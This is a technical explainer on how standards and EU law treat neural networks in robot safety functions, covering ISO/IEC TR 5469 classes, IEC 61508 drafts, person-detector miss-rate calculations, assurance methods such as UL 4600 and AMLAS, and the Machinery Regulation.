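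Frequent stops matter because each one is another chance for the safety function to fail. Suppose the function fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed. A robot that needs to stop once a day would then have one failure in about 274 years, while a robot that needs to stop once a minute during an eight-hour shift would have one in about 208 days.

Level D also requires separation inside the computer. If the policy shares a processor with the safety software, it must not be able to overwrite that software's memory or use up its computing time. TR 5469 mentions sandboxes and hypervisors, which confine a program to its own part of a computer.

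| Component of the warehouse robot | Usage level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network that detects people and triggers a stop | A1 | Makes the safety decision |
| Network that diagnoses camera faults | A2 | Supports the safety system without making the decision |
| Network that proposes stopping distances during design | B1 | Shapes a function that later acts automatically |
| Network that sorts test pictures during design | B2 | Only helps the engineers |
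| Grasping policy with distance monitoring | C | Changes how often the robot has to stop |
| Grasping policy behind a fixed line | D | Has no effect on the safety function |

### Technology classes

A component is in class I if engineers can develop and review it using existing functional safety standards. Some learned components qualify, such as a straight-line formula that a program fits to measurements of a robot's stopping distance under different loads. The formula has two numbers, and after the fitting an engineer can read them, compare them with the physics of braking and check them at the heaviest load. Engineers can therefore treat the formula much like one they wrote themselves.

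In class II, existing standards cover only part of what the component needs, but developers can find additional methods for the rest. In class III, existing standards are also insufficient, and developers cannot find methods to fill the gap.

A single product may contain parts from different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

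TR 5469 combines the levels and classes in a table, which reduces to two rows:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Use existing standards | Use existing standards and suitable extra requirements | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
| D | Use existing standards | Use existing standards | Use existing standards |

TR 5469 has no ready-made list of extra requirements for class II, so the manufacturer has to work them out for each usage level from the methods it reviews.

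A large vision-language-action model that moves the warehouse robot's arm may well be class III, because nobody can analyse how it chooses a movement. The bottom row shows that this doesn't matter at level D, but at level C the same model has no accepted route, even though it is outside the safety function. The robot's maker therefore has a strong reason to choose the fixed line, or another safeguard whose workload doesn't depend on the model.

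TR 5469 is somewhat inconsistent about class III. For systems whose right answers are hard to define, such as those trained by trial and error, it suggests a redesign that brings the AI down to level C. According to its own table, that wouldn't be enough for a class III model. It also suggests using test statistics to help justify class III components, although the table lists no adequate methods for them.

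The table also requires components at levels A to C to do all their learning during development. Components at level D may continue learning in use, so the grasping policy behind the fixed line could keep learning from its mistakes, but the person detector could not.

The weak point of the scheme is the boundary between classes II and III. Both worked examples in TR 5469 involve neural networks at level A1, one in a car and one in a warehouse robot, and both fall in class II because suitable methods seem to exist. But the scheme has no numerical test of when those methods are good enough, so one assessor might accept a manufacturer's methods and put a person detector in class II, while another rejects them and puts the same network in class III.

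### Acceptance criteria in three stages

To show that a network belongs in class II, a manufacturer needs criteria for accepting it. TR 5469 derives them by dividing the making and use of the network into three stages:

1. **Data acquisition:** collecting the pictures or measurements.
2. **Knowledge induction:** training the network on the data and adding human knowledge.
3. **Processing and generation of outputs:** running the trained network on new input.

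For each stage, engineers choose the properties they want, such as robustness against small changes in the picture. They turn each property into specific questions, find methods for answering them, and decide which results they will accept. They then combine the criteria into an argument that the remaining risk is tolerable. They might present this as an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

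In an example from TR 5469, a mobile platform carries materials around an industrial warehouse, and its cameras feed a neural network that estimates the distance to each point in the picture. Ordinary software turns these distances into a three-dimensional view, checks whether anything is too close and, if so, stops the motor. Only the network and the distances it produces need the three-stage treatment, because existing standards cover everything else.

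The example lists properties such as verifiability and robustness, and works through verifiability at the output stage. Engineers have to decide what counts as a correct output and measure the network's errors for single pixels, whole images, image sequences and the full test set. They also have to relate the results to existing standards for safety sensors, look for failures that occur only when several conditions combine, and decide in advance when to stop testing.

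Measuring errors in several ways is important because a network can score well on one measure and still make a dangerous mistake. A 640 by 480 picture has 307,200 pixels. If the network gets 99.9% of them right, about 307 are wrong. A distant worker who appears 10 pixels wide and 30 pixels high covers only 300, so the network could miss the worker completely and still reach 99.9%.

The example gives no thresholds, so the manufacturer has to justify its own. Setting them would be hard in a document that covers every industry, but omitting them leaves the hardest decision to each manufacturer and its assessor.

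At the data stage, the engineers start from the risk assessment. Every dangerous situation in it should have matching pictures, with all reasonable variations and enough examples of each. For example, four postures, four distances, three kinds of lighting, three kinds of clothing and three carried loads make 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 432 combinations. When the requirements are moderately strict, an annex suggests covering every pair of conditions instead, so that crouching, for instance, appears at least once with dim light. This takes only 16 well-chosen combinations.

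Covering pairs of conditions saves a lot of work, but it can miss a danger that arises only when three conditions occur together, such as a crouching worker in dark clothing under dim light. For stricter requirements, the annex therefore suggests considering groups of three or more. Even having a picture of every combination doesn't prove that the network learned the right thing from them.

### A conventional backup

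TR 5469 also describes three ways to build a system around a network so that one wrong output doesn't have to injure anyone. It recommends an architecture that tolerates failures over improving the network alone. The methods can be combined.

In the simplest arrangement, a monitor checks the network and switches to a conventional backup when something looks wrong. The backup may perform worse than the network, or it may just cut the power. In the warehouse robot, a monitor might detect that the camera picture is much darker than any training picture and slow the robot to a crawl, with a laser scanner to stop it if needed.

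The monitor can check the network's input, its output or signals inside it, such as its confidence in the answer. All of these checks can fail. Simple limits on brightness or contrast are unlikely to find every gap in the training data, and a network may give a wrong answer with high confidence. If the monitor is also a neural network, the manufacturer has to show that it doesn't share the first network's weaknesses.

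An invented example shows how many of the detector's misses a monitor has to catch. Suppose a worker approaches the robot three times in every eight hours, and the person detector misses the worker once in 1,000 approaches. Without a monitor, the robot fails to detect someone about once every 2,700 hours. If the monitor catches 99% of these misses, the rate of undetected approaches falls to 3.75 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which meets only performance level b. For level d, the monitor would have to catch more than 99.7%, even before the manufacturer counts hardware failures.

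The switch to a backup also has to happen in time. If the robot is travelling too fast to stop, even a perfect backup won't help. Some tasks may have no safe backup, because neither a simpler controller nor cutting the power would keep people safe.

### A supervisor with limits

A supervisor can restrict the network's output to a safe range instead of replacing it. This suits the grasping policy, just as ISO 10218's limits on speed and position suit learned control of a factory arm.

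The limits must account for the robot's momentum, because a supervisor that waits until the robot reaches the edge of its permitted area will act too late. TR 5469 suggests barrier functions, which calculate the positions and speeds from which the robot can still stay safe. Parma and colleagues used the same kind of mathematics for their robot arm.

Limits that are too tight remove the benefit of learning. If the supervisor returns the robot to the fixed route every time the policy selects a shorter one to the shelf, the warehouse gains nothing over using an ordinary program.

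A supervisor is of little use for the person detector. The network outputs either "person" or "no person", and the supervisor can't check whether "no person" is safe unless it has another way to detect people. It could always output "person", but then the robot would never move.

### Several different networks

When engineers have neither a conventional backup nor known limits, the option Egawa and Mariani present is redundancy, which means using several networks and comparing their outputs. For a protective stop, the cautious rule is to stop if any network detects a person, though this causes more unnecessary stops.

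The benefit of using two networks depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two person detectors misses a worker once in 1,000 approaches. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a worker once in a million approaches. With three approaches every eight hours, that is 3.75 × 10⁻⁷ misses per hour, within the range for level d. But if each network also misses one in ten of the workers the other misses, both miss a worker once in 10,000 approaches. The rate is then a hundred times higher, which is only good enough for level a.

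Two networks trained on the same pictures are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If none of the pictures shows a worker on a ladder, both networks may fail to detect one. TR 5469 therefore recommends diversity, such as using different development teams, training data, rules for labelling the pictures, and sensors. In dim light, a thermal camera may detect a worker whom two ordinary cameras miss.

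Even different teams might both overlook the worker on the ladder. TR 5469 calls for evidence, including simulations, that the networks have no common cause of failure, so the manufacturer can't assume this just because two teams worked separately.

### Ladkin's criticism

Ladkin objects to the view of AI underlying TR 5469. In the passage Ladkin quotes, an AI system consists of a model, which holds knowledge about the application, and an algorithm, which uses the model to produce an answer such as a prediction. Ladkin compares the model to an oracle that answers questions. The algorithm is ordinary software, so existing safety standards can cover it.

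This description suits a network that looks for anomalies in medical scans, but Ladkin argues that it doesn't suit adaptive control, in which a network changes how a machine responds. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with such a system. One aim was to let the pilot fly normally after the aircraft had lost some of its control surfaces, for example to battle damage. The network's output helps move the aircraft, so a wrong output can directly cause harm. In Ladkin's view, such a controller has no separate algorithm that engineers could treat as ordinary software, so TR 5469 doesn't adequately address its safety.

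The published text addresses part of this. It refers to a model and its parameters, the numbers that training produces, and no longer divides an AI system into a model and an algorithm, as the text Ladkin quoted did. In a neural controller, the model would be the network's structure and the parameters its trained values. This description fits both a controller that moves an aircraft and a network that detects people. The published text also defines "AI model", which Ladkin had found undefined.

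The objection is stronger for controllers that keep learning in use. TR 5469 allows such learning only at level D, where the network can't affect the safety function. If a wrong command from the network could crash an aircraft and no separate safety function could prevent the crash, the scheme offers no way to justify using the network.

Ladkin suggests judging a model by whether the questions it answers have definite answers, how accurate its answers are, and whether people can trace the reasons for them. A model may answer vague questions accurately. "Is there a person?" is vague when only a sleeve is visible behind a box, while "Is anything closer than 1.2 metres?" has a definite answer that an engineer can check with a tape measure. The warehouse example in TR 5469 uses a question of the definite kind, because its network estimates distances and ordinary software stops the robot if anything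 is too close. The drawback is that the robot also stops for a stray box.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The classes are now moving from guidance into IEC 61508, which contains requirements. Its third edition will replace the one from 2010.

In February 2025, national committees received a draft of Part 1, the general requirements, of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). Under this draft, the standard applies to class I software in the usual way, but to class II software only together with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a Technical Specification still in development. A manufacturer using a class II person detector would therefore have to meet the requirements of both documents.

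The draft scope of Part 1 doesn't cover class III software. Class III appears only in a note, which allows hardware running software of any class to have a safety integrity level (SIL). A computer running a class III network could have a SIL, but this would be evidence only about the computer, and the network could still fail to detect a worker even if the hardware worked perfectly.

The draft scope of Part 3, which covers software, is different. One item in the version on the consultation page, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, lists classes I, II and III. Read literally, the item would bring class III into Part 3's scope. It attaches no condition to class II and refers to TS 22440 only in a note "for further details".

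This is probably a drafting error rather than a decision to admit class III. The sentence is garbled and seems to be missing words. The cross-references are also inconsistent, since Part 1 cites clauses 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 of Part 4 for the class definitions, while Part 3 cites clauses 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. Part 3's numbers look more plausible because clause 3.2.17 in IEC's draft of Part 4 defines a way of checking software tools. A manufacturer shouldn't rely on the wording of either draft to justify a class III network.

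The final vote on Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November 2026. The summary of the final draft of Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), still lists the clarification on AI among the main changes, but IEC's summary of the final draft of Part 3 doesn't mention AI. The final wording on class II and class III may differ from the earlier drafts. The 61508 Association expects the third edition in early 2027.

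The new edition will probably say little about how to develop a neural network. According to its summary, Part 1 sets requirements on the newly clarified subjects only for hazard and risk analysis, and refers to outside guidance for the rest. The 2025 draft of Part 3 has no clause or annex with machine learning in its title. The headings in its annex on "data driven systems" concern software that users configure by setting parameters, not the training of neural networks.

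### The missing requirements in TS 22440

The methods for class II therefore have to come from TS 22440, a planned three-part Technical Specification on the same subject as TR 5469. A joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it. BSI describes the series as a guide for developers who build AI into safety functions. Like TR 5469, it also covers conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment and the use of AI to design safety functions.

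Part 3 of the series will contain application examples. ISO registered the project in May 2024, and the comment period on the committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to Serbia's standards institute. The examples could still change considerably before publication. The status of Parts 1 and 2 is unclear.

A manufacturer could manage without the examples in Part 3, but the draft of IEC 61508-1 makes class II depend on the additional requirements in the series. If IEC publishes the new edition before those requirements are ready, a manufacturer could classify its person detector as class II and still be unable to show that the detector meets the standard.

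## What evidence would justify giving a neural network a safety function?

Suppose the factory wants to replace the laser scanner at the palletising arm with cameras on the ceiling. The arm would make a protective stop when a neural network detected a person in the pictures. The scanner stops the arm for anything that crosses its line, including a driverless truck with an empty pallet. The network could tell the truck from a person and let the arm keep working.

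While the requirements in TS 22440 are missing, the manufacturer has to justify the network in other ways. The manufacturer needs to know how often the cameras would fail to detect someone during a whole approach in this factory's conditions. It also needs a good argument about the people and situations that its tests left out. Standards for protective sensors help with measuring the failure rate, and standards for cars help with the argument.

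### What a scanner's manufacturer has to show

IEC 61496 is the series of standards for devices that detect people without touching them. Part 3 covers laser scanners, which send out infrared light and calculate an object's position from the reflection. The current edition (IEC, 2025) defines a scanner's detection zone as the area where it detects a specified test piece with a required minimum probability.

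For an ordinary flat scanning area, the test piece is a cylinder. Acktar's *Safety Scanner calibration*, a supplier's page based on an earlier edition, gives a diameter of 30 to 200 millimetres and a surface that reflects 1.6% to 2.0% of the scanner's light. A scanner that detects a thin, very dark cylinder should also detect a thicker, brighter leg in the same place.

Engineers can also calculate the effect of measurement noise. Suppose the measured distances are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. If the designer allows an extra 5 centimetres, only about three measurements in ten million will overstate an object's distance by more than that. An annex to the standard uses this method to relate the scatter to the probability of detection.

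The scanner must also detect its own faults. If a single fault stops a type 3 scanner from detecting anything, the scanner must lock the machine out within its normal response time. If the fault only makes detection worse, the limit is five seconds. IEC suggests that a scanner with a rotating mirror check itself by scanning a fixed reference object outside the detection zone. Rockwell Automation lists one type 3 scanner at 8 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 1,400 years of non-stop operation.

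These methods don't work well for the network. The cylinder is a poor test for it, as it is in the test for driverless trucks, and no formula relates noise in a picture to the chance that the network will miss someone. The manufacturer could show the network a stored picture of a person every few seconds, which would reveal a broken processor but not a tendency to miss workers who crouch.

### Cameras and the sensor standards

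A camera can be a protective device without machine learning. IEC TS 61496-4-3 covers pairs of cameras a fixed distance apart, with software that uses the differences between the two pictures to calculate how far away an object is. Low contrast and repeating patterns can confuse this calculation. Both weaknesses follow from the measuring method, so testers know which conditions to test. A neural network's weaknesses depend on its training data and are much harder to predict.

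The standards for scanners and for camera pairs both exclude "complex classification" of the detected object. The factory wants the network so that it can tell a person from a truck, which is classification. Even for the simpler devices that the camera standard covers, IEC recommends an independent expert review. It also reports the working group's view that a device is unsuitable for safety if the review can't establish a high level of confidence.

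IEC TS 62998-1, a Technical Specification from 2019, covers sensors that have no adequate standard of their own, and its scope includes classification. The manufacturer has to specify which objects the sensor must detect, their physical properties, and the conditions in which the sensor will work. The manufacturer must then show by analysis and tests that the sensor detects the objects under those conditions. The specification also sets a minimum probability that the sensor's decision is right.

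The physical properties that matter for a scanner are size, position, speed and reflectivity, and a laboratory can measure all of them. Nobody can make such a list for a network that recognises people. The manufacturer can't rely on operating hours instead, because TS 62998-1 doesn't consider "proven in use" evidence.

Part 3 of the series, from 2023, has separate flowcharts for algorithms that engineers base on requirements and algorithms based on training data. But IEC presents the document as guidance, so it is a weak basis for a certificate.

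IEC is now turning Part 1 into a full International Standard. Voting on the draft closed on 1 May 2026, and IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), the draft's entry in a Slovenian catalogue, gives September 2027 as the expected publication date. The main changes concern radiation, cybersecurity and the use of models, and do not mention machine learning. However, the draft adds Part 3 to its normative references, so some of the guidance on trained algorithms may become binding.

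### One failure in 100 billion images

Performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 30 × 3,600 × 1,000,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹¹ images in that time. If every image the network got wrong caused a dangerous failure and the errors were independent, it could get only about one image in 100 billion wrong. No test set is nearly large enough to demonstrate such a low error rate.

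But the network can miss a worker in one image and still detect them in time to stop the arm safely. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a worker moves about 5 centimetres between two images. If the network detects them in the next image, the arm stops one thirtieth of a second later than it would have otherwise. The manufacturer can allow for this delay in the separation distance.

What matters is whether the network detects the worker in time. Suppose a worker approaches three times in every eight hours, and the cameras have a third of a second, or ten images, to detect them. The arm stops if any of the ten images shows a person. Level d then allows the network to miss a whole approach about once in 375,000 approaches:

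10⁻⁶ ÷ (3 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁶

If the ten images were independent, the network could miss the worker in 27% of images, because 0.27 to the tenth power is below this limit. The permitted error rate for the same network rises from one in 100 billion images to more than one in four.

The second result is far too optimistic because successive images are nearly the same. If a box hides most of a worker's body in one image, it almost certainly still hides it a thirtieth of a second later. The network is then likely to make the same mistake ten times in a row.

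Suppose that in one of every 10,000 approaches, the worker looks so unusual that the network misses them in every image. This rate is only good enough for level a, as with two networks that share a weakness, and taking 100 images instead of ten would not help. The manufacturer has to find these cases and make them rarer than one in 375,000 approaches.

### A person detector in the laboratory

An experiment at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS shows how important this assumption is. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues describe a robot arm that should stop for people but not for driverless vehicles (*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*). Three ceiling cameras record colour and depth from different angles, and a neural network searches the images for people and vehicles.

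The team tested the network on 2,520 images in which they had marked 7,532 people. It missed 1,897 of them, or about 25%. The team had deliberately included difficult cases, such as people who were partly hidden or completely covered, so this figure is not an estimate of how often the network would miss someone on an ordinary working day.

The target was performance level b, which allows fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. The team calculated that nine consecutive images would be enough, since 0.25⁹ is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. They point out that this is valid only if the images are statistically independent, which would mean that the network has no systematic weaknesses.

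Their results contradict that condition. The network had trouble with a person bending down to tie a shoe and with another whose body was mostly hidden behind a box. Nine images would reduce a 25% miss rate to four in a million if the network missed people at random, but would leave it at 25% if the network always missed the same quarter of the people. The actual miss rate over nine images is presumably somewhere in between, but it can't be worked out from the average miss rate.

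The calculation also compares a probability per group of nine images with a limit per hour, so whether the result meets the limit depends on how often people are near the robot. With three approaches in eight hours and one group of images for each, a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per group gives about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, which is well within the limit for level b. If someone stays near the robot all the time, a camera taking 30 images a second records 12,000 separate groups an hour, and the network would miss the person in all nine images of a group about once every 20 hours on average.

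Level b may also be too low. ISO 10218 sets level d as the default for the protective stop, and a safety function can't reach a higher level than its weakest part, as Leuze's *Electro-sensitive protective devices* explains. A stop that depends on a level b camera therefore can't exceed level b, however good the safety controller and brakes are.

Combining images also adds delay. Nine images take 0.3 seconds, and a worker walks 0.48 metres in that time, so the separation distance has to grow by up to that much. Such a delay is not unusual for a protective sensor. Keyence's *Specs Safety Laser Scanner SZ series* lists response times from 60 milliseconds for two scans to 480 milliseconds for 16.

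False alarms are a bigger problem if a single detection stops the arm. A network that falsely detects a person in one of every 10,000 images would stop the arm about 11 times an hour. Requiring two or three detections would reduce these stops but make the system more likely to miss someone.

### Looking for failures without a fault

A neural network can miss a worker behind a box even when the camera, processor and software all work as designed. Carmakers met the same problem with driver assistance systems and wrote a separate standard for it, ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a function has no fault but isn't good enough for the situation.

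Under ISO 21448, developers must look for triggering conditions, circumstances that turn a weakness in the system into dangerous behaviour. Low sun, for example, might make a car's camera miss a pedestrian. The developers improve the function or restrict its use, then test it in the known dangerous situations. They must also search for unknown ones, for instance through long drives in varied traffic, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

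The search for triggering conditions is easy to adapt to robots. Kurzidem and colleagues recommend keeping a library of these conditions for later projects to reuse, and they sorted their detector's weaknesses into three groups. The last column of the table adds illustrative examples of what could still go wrong.

| Weakness | Example | Remedy | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something hides the person | Worker carrying a large box | Three cameras at different angles | Stacked pallets block the other two views |
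| Unusual posture | Worker tying a shoe | Motion detection without AI | Worker keeps still |
| Unexpected appearance | Worker in a fire protection suit | More varied training pictures | Factory introduces new clothing later |

Motion detection is an attractive backup because its mistakes should differ from the network's, but it can't tell a person from a truck. If the system ignores movement wherever the network reports a truck, a worker whom the network mistakes for a truck loses both protections. Stopping the arm for any unexplained movement would be safer, though it would interrupt work more often than the factory wanted.

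The car standard's test scenarios and traffic statistics are of little use in a factory. However, conditions are easier to control in a factory than on a public road. The operator can control the lighting, keep pallets out of the cameras' view, and require everyone to wear the same bright vest. Each measure removes triggering conditions, but the manufacturer then has to consider what happens when someone doesn't follow it, such as a visitor who forgets the vest.

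### From triggering conditions to a development process

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document on AI in road vehicles, accepts that developers can't write a complete specification for a trained component at the start. They begin with an incomplete one, collect data, train and test the network, and look for the causes of its mistakes. They change the requirements, the data or the system and repeat the process until they have enough evidence for a safety argument. After the product is in use, they keep checking whether the argument still holds.

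A description of the operating conditions, which carmakers call the operational design domain, partly replaces the missing specification. For the robot arm, Kurzidem and colleagues described the light, dust and temperature in the hall, the people and vehicles that move through it, and anything that could hide a person. They assumed that people walk at up to 1.6 metres per second and move their arms and legs at up to 2 metres per second.

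These limits define what the manufacturer has to test and what the factory has to guarantee. A worker who runs to answer an alarm is outside the limits, so even perfect test results within them are no evidence that the arm would stop in time. The manufacturer could extend the limits to include running people and accept a larger separation distance.

ISO/PAS 8800 also covers properties beyond the miss rate, such as robustness, which means that small disturbances don't change the result. One possible requirement, given by the Fraunhofer team, is that slight noise in clear images may cause at most 0.01% additional errors. Meeting it would make a sudden miss from electronic noise less likely, but it wouldn't help the network detect a worker in a posture it never learned.

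The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns in its introduction to ISO/IEC TR 5469 that repeated common examples can steer a model away from rare but real cases. A million more pictures of workers walking upright could leave a crouching worker no better protected, or even less protected. The manufacturer should report results separately for each posture, type of clothing and light level.

The Fraunhofer team used the process because it transfers well to robots. The details transfer less well, because car developers have standard ways to describe roads and weather and the team found no equivalent for factories. Even when developers follow the process, whether a 25% miss rate, or any other, is acceptable depends on the risk assessment for the particular arm.

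### Putting the argument together

Test results need an argument that connects them to the worker's safety. UL 4600, a US standard written mainly for self-driving vehicles, requires the manufacturer to present this argument as a safety case, its name for an assurance case. The manufacturer states a claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each one with evidence. An independent assessor then looks for gaps.

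For the arm, the main claim could be that it always stops before it can hurt someone. This depends on whether the cameras cover every approach to the arm, whether the network detects a person within a third of a second, and whether the arm can brake in the remaining distance. An assessor might ask what happens when someone parks a tall trolley under one camera. If the manufacturer has no answer, a low miss rate won't be enough to support the claim.

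UL 4600 lists many topics that the safety case must address, including machine learning, maintenance and foreseeable misuse. These lists make it harder to leave out an awkward subject. The standard also requires manufacturers to define indicators that would show, after sale, that part of the argument is wrong. For the cameras, one such indicator could be the number of people the network detects later than expected.

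Most of UL 4600 applies to any autonomous machine, although a robot manufacturer would have to replace its traffic examples. It sets no maximum rate at which a detector may miss people, so two manufacturers could both follow it and reach different conclusions about how good a person detector must be.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, goes into more detail about the trained component. Its name is short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages, and each produces evidence and a part of the argument. For the arm, they could look like this:

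1. **Scope:** describe what the cameras must do and which other safeguards protect the worker.
2. **Requirements:** turn "stop before contact" into a measurable requirement, such as detecting every worker within ten images in all permitted lighting.
3. **Data:** specify and collect pictures that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. **Training:** record why the developers chose this kind of network and how they trained it.
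5. **Verification:** test the finished network on pictures that its developers have never seen.
6. **Deployment:** install the network in the real system and check that the earlier assumptions still hold.

The unseen images matter because the ISO/PAS 8800 process involves many rounds of testing and improvement. If the developers retrain the network until it passes the same 2,520 images, the result shows that it can handle those images, but is much weaker evidence of how it will respond to a worker it hasn't seen. A separate test set that the developers can't use to tune the network gives a fairer result.

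AMLAS isn't specific to cars, so it applies to robots more directly than the other methods. It is meant mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before sale, which makes it a better fit for the person detector than for a controller that learns by trial and error. The manufacturer must already know what the whole system needs from the network, because AMLAS starts from the system's safety requirements.

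### A trial with the scanner still in charge

Before the cameras replace the scanner, the factory could run both together. The scanner would still stop the arm, and the network would only record what it would have done. Whenever the scanner detected someone, engineers would check whether the network detected them too, and how quickly. A miss would provide useful evidence without putting anyone in extra danger.

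Such a trial uses the real lighting, clothing and boxes, but it takes a long time. Level d requires 1.1 million approaches without a miss. One arm records about 3,300 approaches in a year of non-stop operation, so even 100 arms would need nearly three and a half years.

The trial also records nothing when the scanner and the network both miss someone. A person would have to check some of the video, or the factory could add a different sensor during the trial.

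A trial of a few weeks can't demonstrate level d, but it can show that a network isn't good enough. Ten misses in the first 3,000 approaches would be enough to reject it. The long search for triggering conditions and the short trial are therefore useful together, even though neither establishes the required failure rate.

### Confidence scores and runtime filters

Many networks give a confidence score with each answer, and IEC TS 62998-1 allows a sensor to supply such information to the rest of the system. The arm could then slow down whenever the score is low. This helps only if the score is calibrated, meaning that when the network gives 99% confidence that the area is empty, someone is there in only about 1% of those images.

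A manufacturer can check a network's calibration on test images, but the result may not hold in a different hall. Calibration is also measured across images, as the miss rate is, so a network could be well calibrated on average and still be confidently wrong throughout the approach of one worker in unusual clothing.

A filter that corrects the robot's movements doesn't solve this problem either. The controller by Parma and colleagues, for instance, needs the person's position, which their simulation took from a recording, so it didn't test a detector. If the network fails to detect a person in the hall, even a perfect filter may allow the arm to move at full speed.

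Such filters are more useful for learned control, where a scanner can supply the person's position, so the evidence doesn't depend on a network recognising people.

### What a certificate covers

In February 2026 the US company Mantis Robotics announced that SGS Fimko, a Finnish test company, had issued a safety certificate for its MR-1 arm, which can move at up to 10 metres per second without a fence. According to the announcement, *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026), the arm uses "Physical AI" and all its safety features meet level d. A reader could easily take this to mean that SGS Fimko has approved a neural network for a safety function.

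In its announcement, the company doesn't say that any certified function contains a trained model. It describes the detection as "range-based", meaning that the arm measures how far away objects are, which ordinary software can do without recognising a person. The certified part is therefore probably a conventional function beside the AI, although the announcement doesn't rule out a learned component.

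The certificate lists two standards, ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, and ISO 10218-1 has no requirements on machine learning. The certificate is still valuable because a certified distance measurement can also protect people from an arm with learned control. However, it covers only the robot, so the integrator still has to assess the application.

When an announcement mentions both "AI" and "level d", a buyer can't tell whether the level applies to the AI. The certificate or its technical report should identify the certified function and the sensors and software that carry it out. If these include a trained network, the buyer should also ask for the miss rate per approach, the postures and lighting tested, and the conditions under which the result is valid. For the palletising arm, a certificate based on tests in a bright hall with walking workers would not cover a worker who crouches in a dim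 corner to free a box.

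## What does European law require when a safety function has been learned?

A company that sells a robot in the EU has to meet the EU's machinery law, whatever certificates the robot already has. That law is the Machinery Directive of 2006 until 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces it. The Regulation requires an independent assessment of some safety functions that use machine learning. Specialists disagree about whether this requirement covers a neural network whose training ended before sale, such as the palletising arm's person detector.

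### What the old directive left out

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) lists risks from new technology that the 2006 directive did not cover well enough. These risks come from people increasingly working right beside robots, from connected machines, and from software updates that can change how a machine behaves after it is sold. The directive was also written on the assumption that someone drives or guides every moving machine, so it had no requirements for driverless ones.

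The Commission's concern about machine learning was whether manufacturers could carry out a full risk assessment before sale. Such an assessment is hard for the person detector because nobody can list every posture and piece of clothing that might cause it to miss a worker.

The Commission also wanted to update the directive's 15-year-old list of high-risk machines. It proposed adding machines with AI systems that fulfil a safety function, and no longer letting manufacturers assess listed machines themselves. The final law refers to "self-evolving behaviour" instead of AI, and still lets manufacturers assess many listed products themselves under certain conditions.

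### Which robots the Regulation covers

The Regulation covers most robots in factories, warehouses and public buildings. It excludes household appliances, military machines, and machines built for temporary research use in a laboratory. If a more specific EU law covers a risk, as the medical devices law does for surgical robots, that law applies instead.

A bare robot arm counts as partly completed machinery. Its manufacturer has to document its safety but doesn't need the assessments described below. The integrator who adds a gripper and sets the arm up for a task becomes the manufacturer of the finished machine and is responsible for its assessment. That assessment could be difficult if the arm comes with a learned safety function, since the integrator may know little about the training data.

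### When a manufacturer needs an outside assessor

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, declare that they meet the law and attach the CE marking. Annex I of the Regulation lists the exceptions. Products in Part A of the annex always need a notified body, an independent organisation authorised under EU law to assess products before sale. Part A has six entries. Four cover conventional equipment, such as lifts for servicing vehicles, and two cover machine learning:

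- **Point 5** covers safety components that use machine learning to carry out a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A safety component is a device or piece of software that a company sells separately to protect people.
- **Point 6** covers machines with a built-in system of the same kind that nobody has sold separately.

If the arm's manufacturer buys a ready-made camera system, point 5 may apply to the system's supplier. If the manufacturer develops its own, point 6 may apply to the arm, but the notified body then has to assess only the learned system and can leave the gripper and the conveyor to the manufacturer. A manufacturer doesn't need a second assessment just because it builds in a component that has already passed one.

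The manufacturer can choose between three procedures. In the first, the notified body examines the design and a sample of the product, and the manufacturer then makes sure that every later unit matches the sample. In the second, the notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's whole quality system. In the third, it checks each machine individually, which suits a one-off installation.

In August 2026, EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, noted in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that no harmonised standards on AI were available under the Regulation. Whichever procedure the manufacturer chooses, the notified body therefore has to judge the network directly against the law's general requirements, and another body might judge the same network differently.

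Under the Regulation, a product category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious potential risk and, for example, lacks harmonised standards or a reliable method of risk assessment. The Commission can move a category to Part B, where self-assessment is possible, so good standards for learned safety functions could eventually make a notified body unnecessary.

### What the Regulation requires of the robot

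Annex III contains the essential health and safety requirements, which apply whether or not a manufacturer needs a notified body. A manufacturer has to assess hazards that may arise later if the machine's behaviour evolves as intended. For machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, the annex adds these requirements:

- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
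- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Software that carries out a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- The machine must respond to people appropriately and communicate what it is going to do in a way operators understand, where this is relevant.

A position limit and a protective stop could keep the palletising arm within its movement space, as they do under EN ISO 10218. Keeping the arm to its defined task is harder if a worker can give it any instruction in ordinary language.

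Other requirements apply to every control system. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could cause danger, even while the machine is learning. A learned model could therefore adjust the robot's grip during use, but it could not raise the arm's speed limit.

Under the Regulation, manufacturers should also pay particular attention to preventing a held object from falling. Limits on speed and force can't prevent this, so they need another safeguard.

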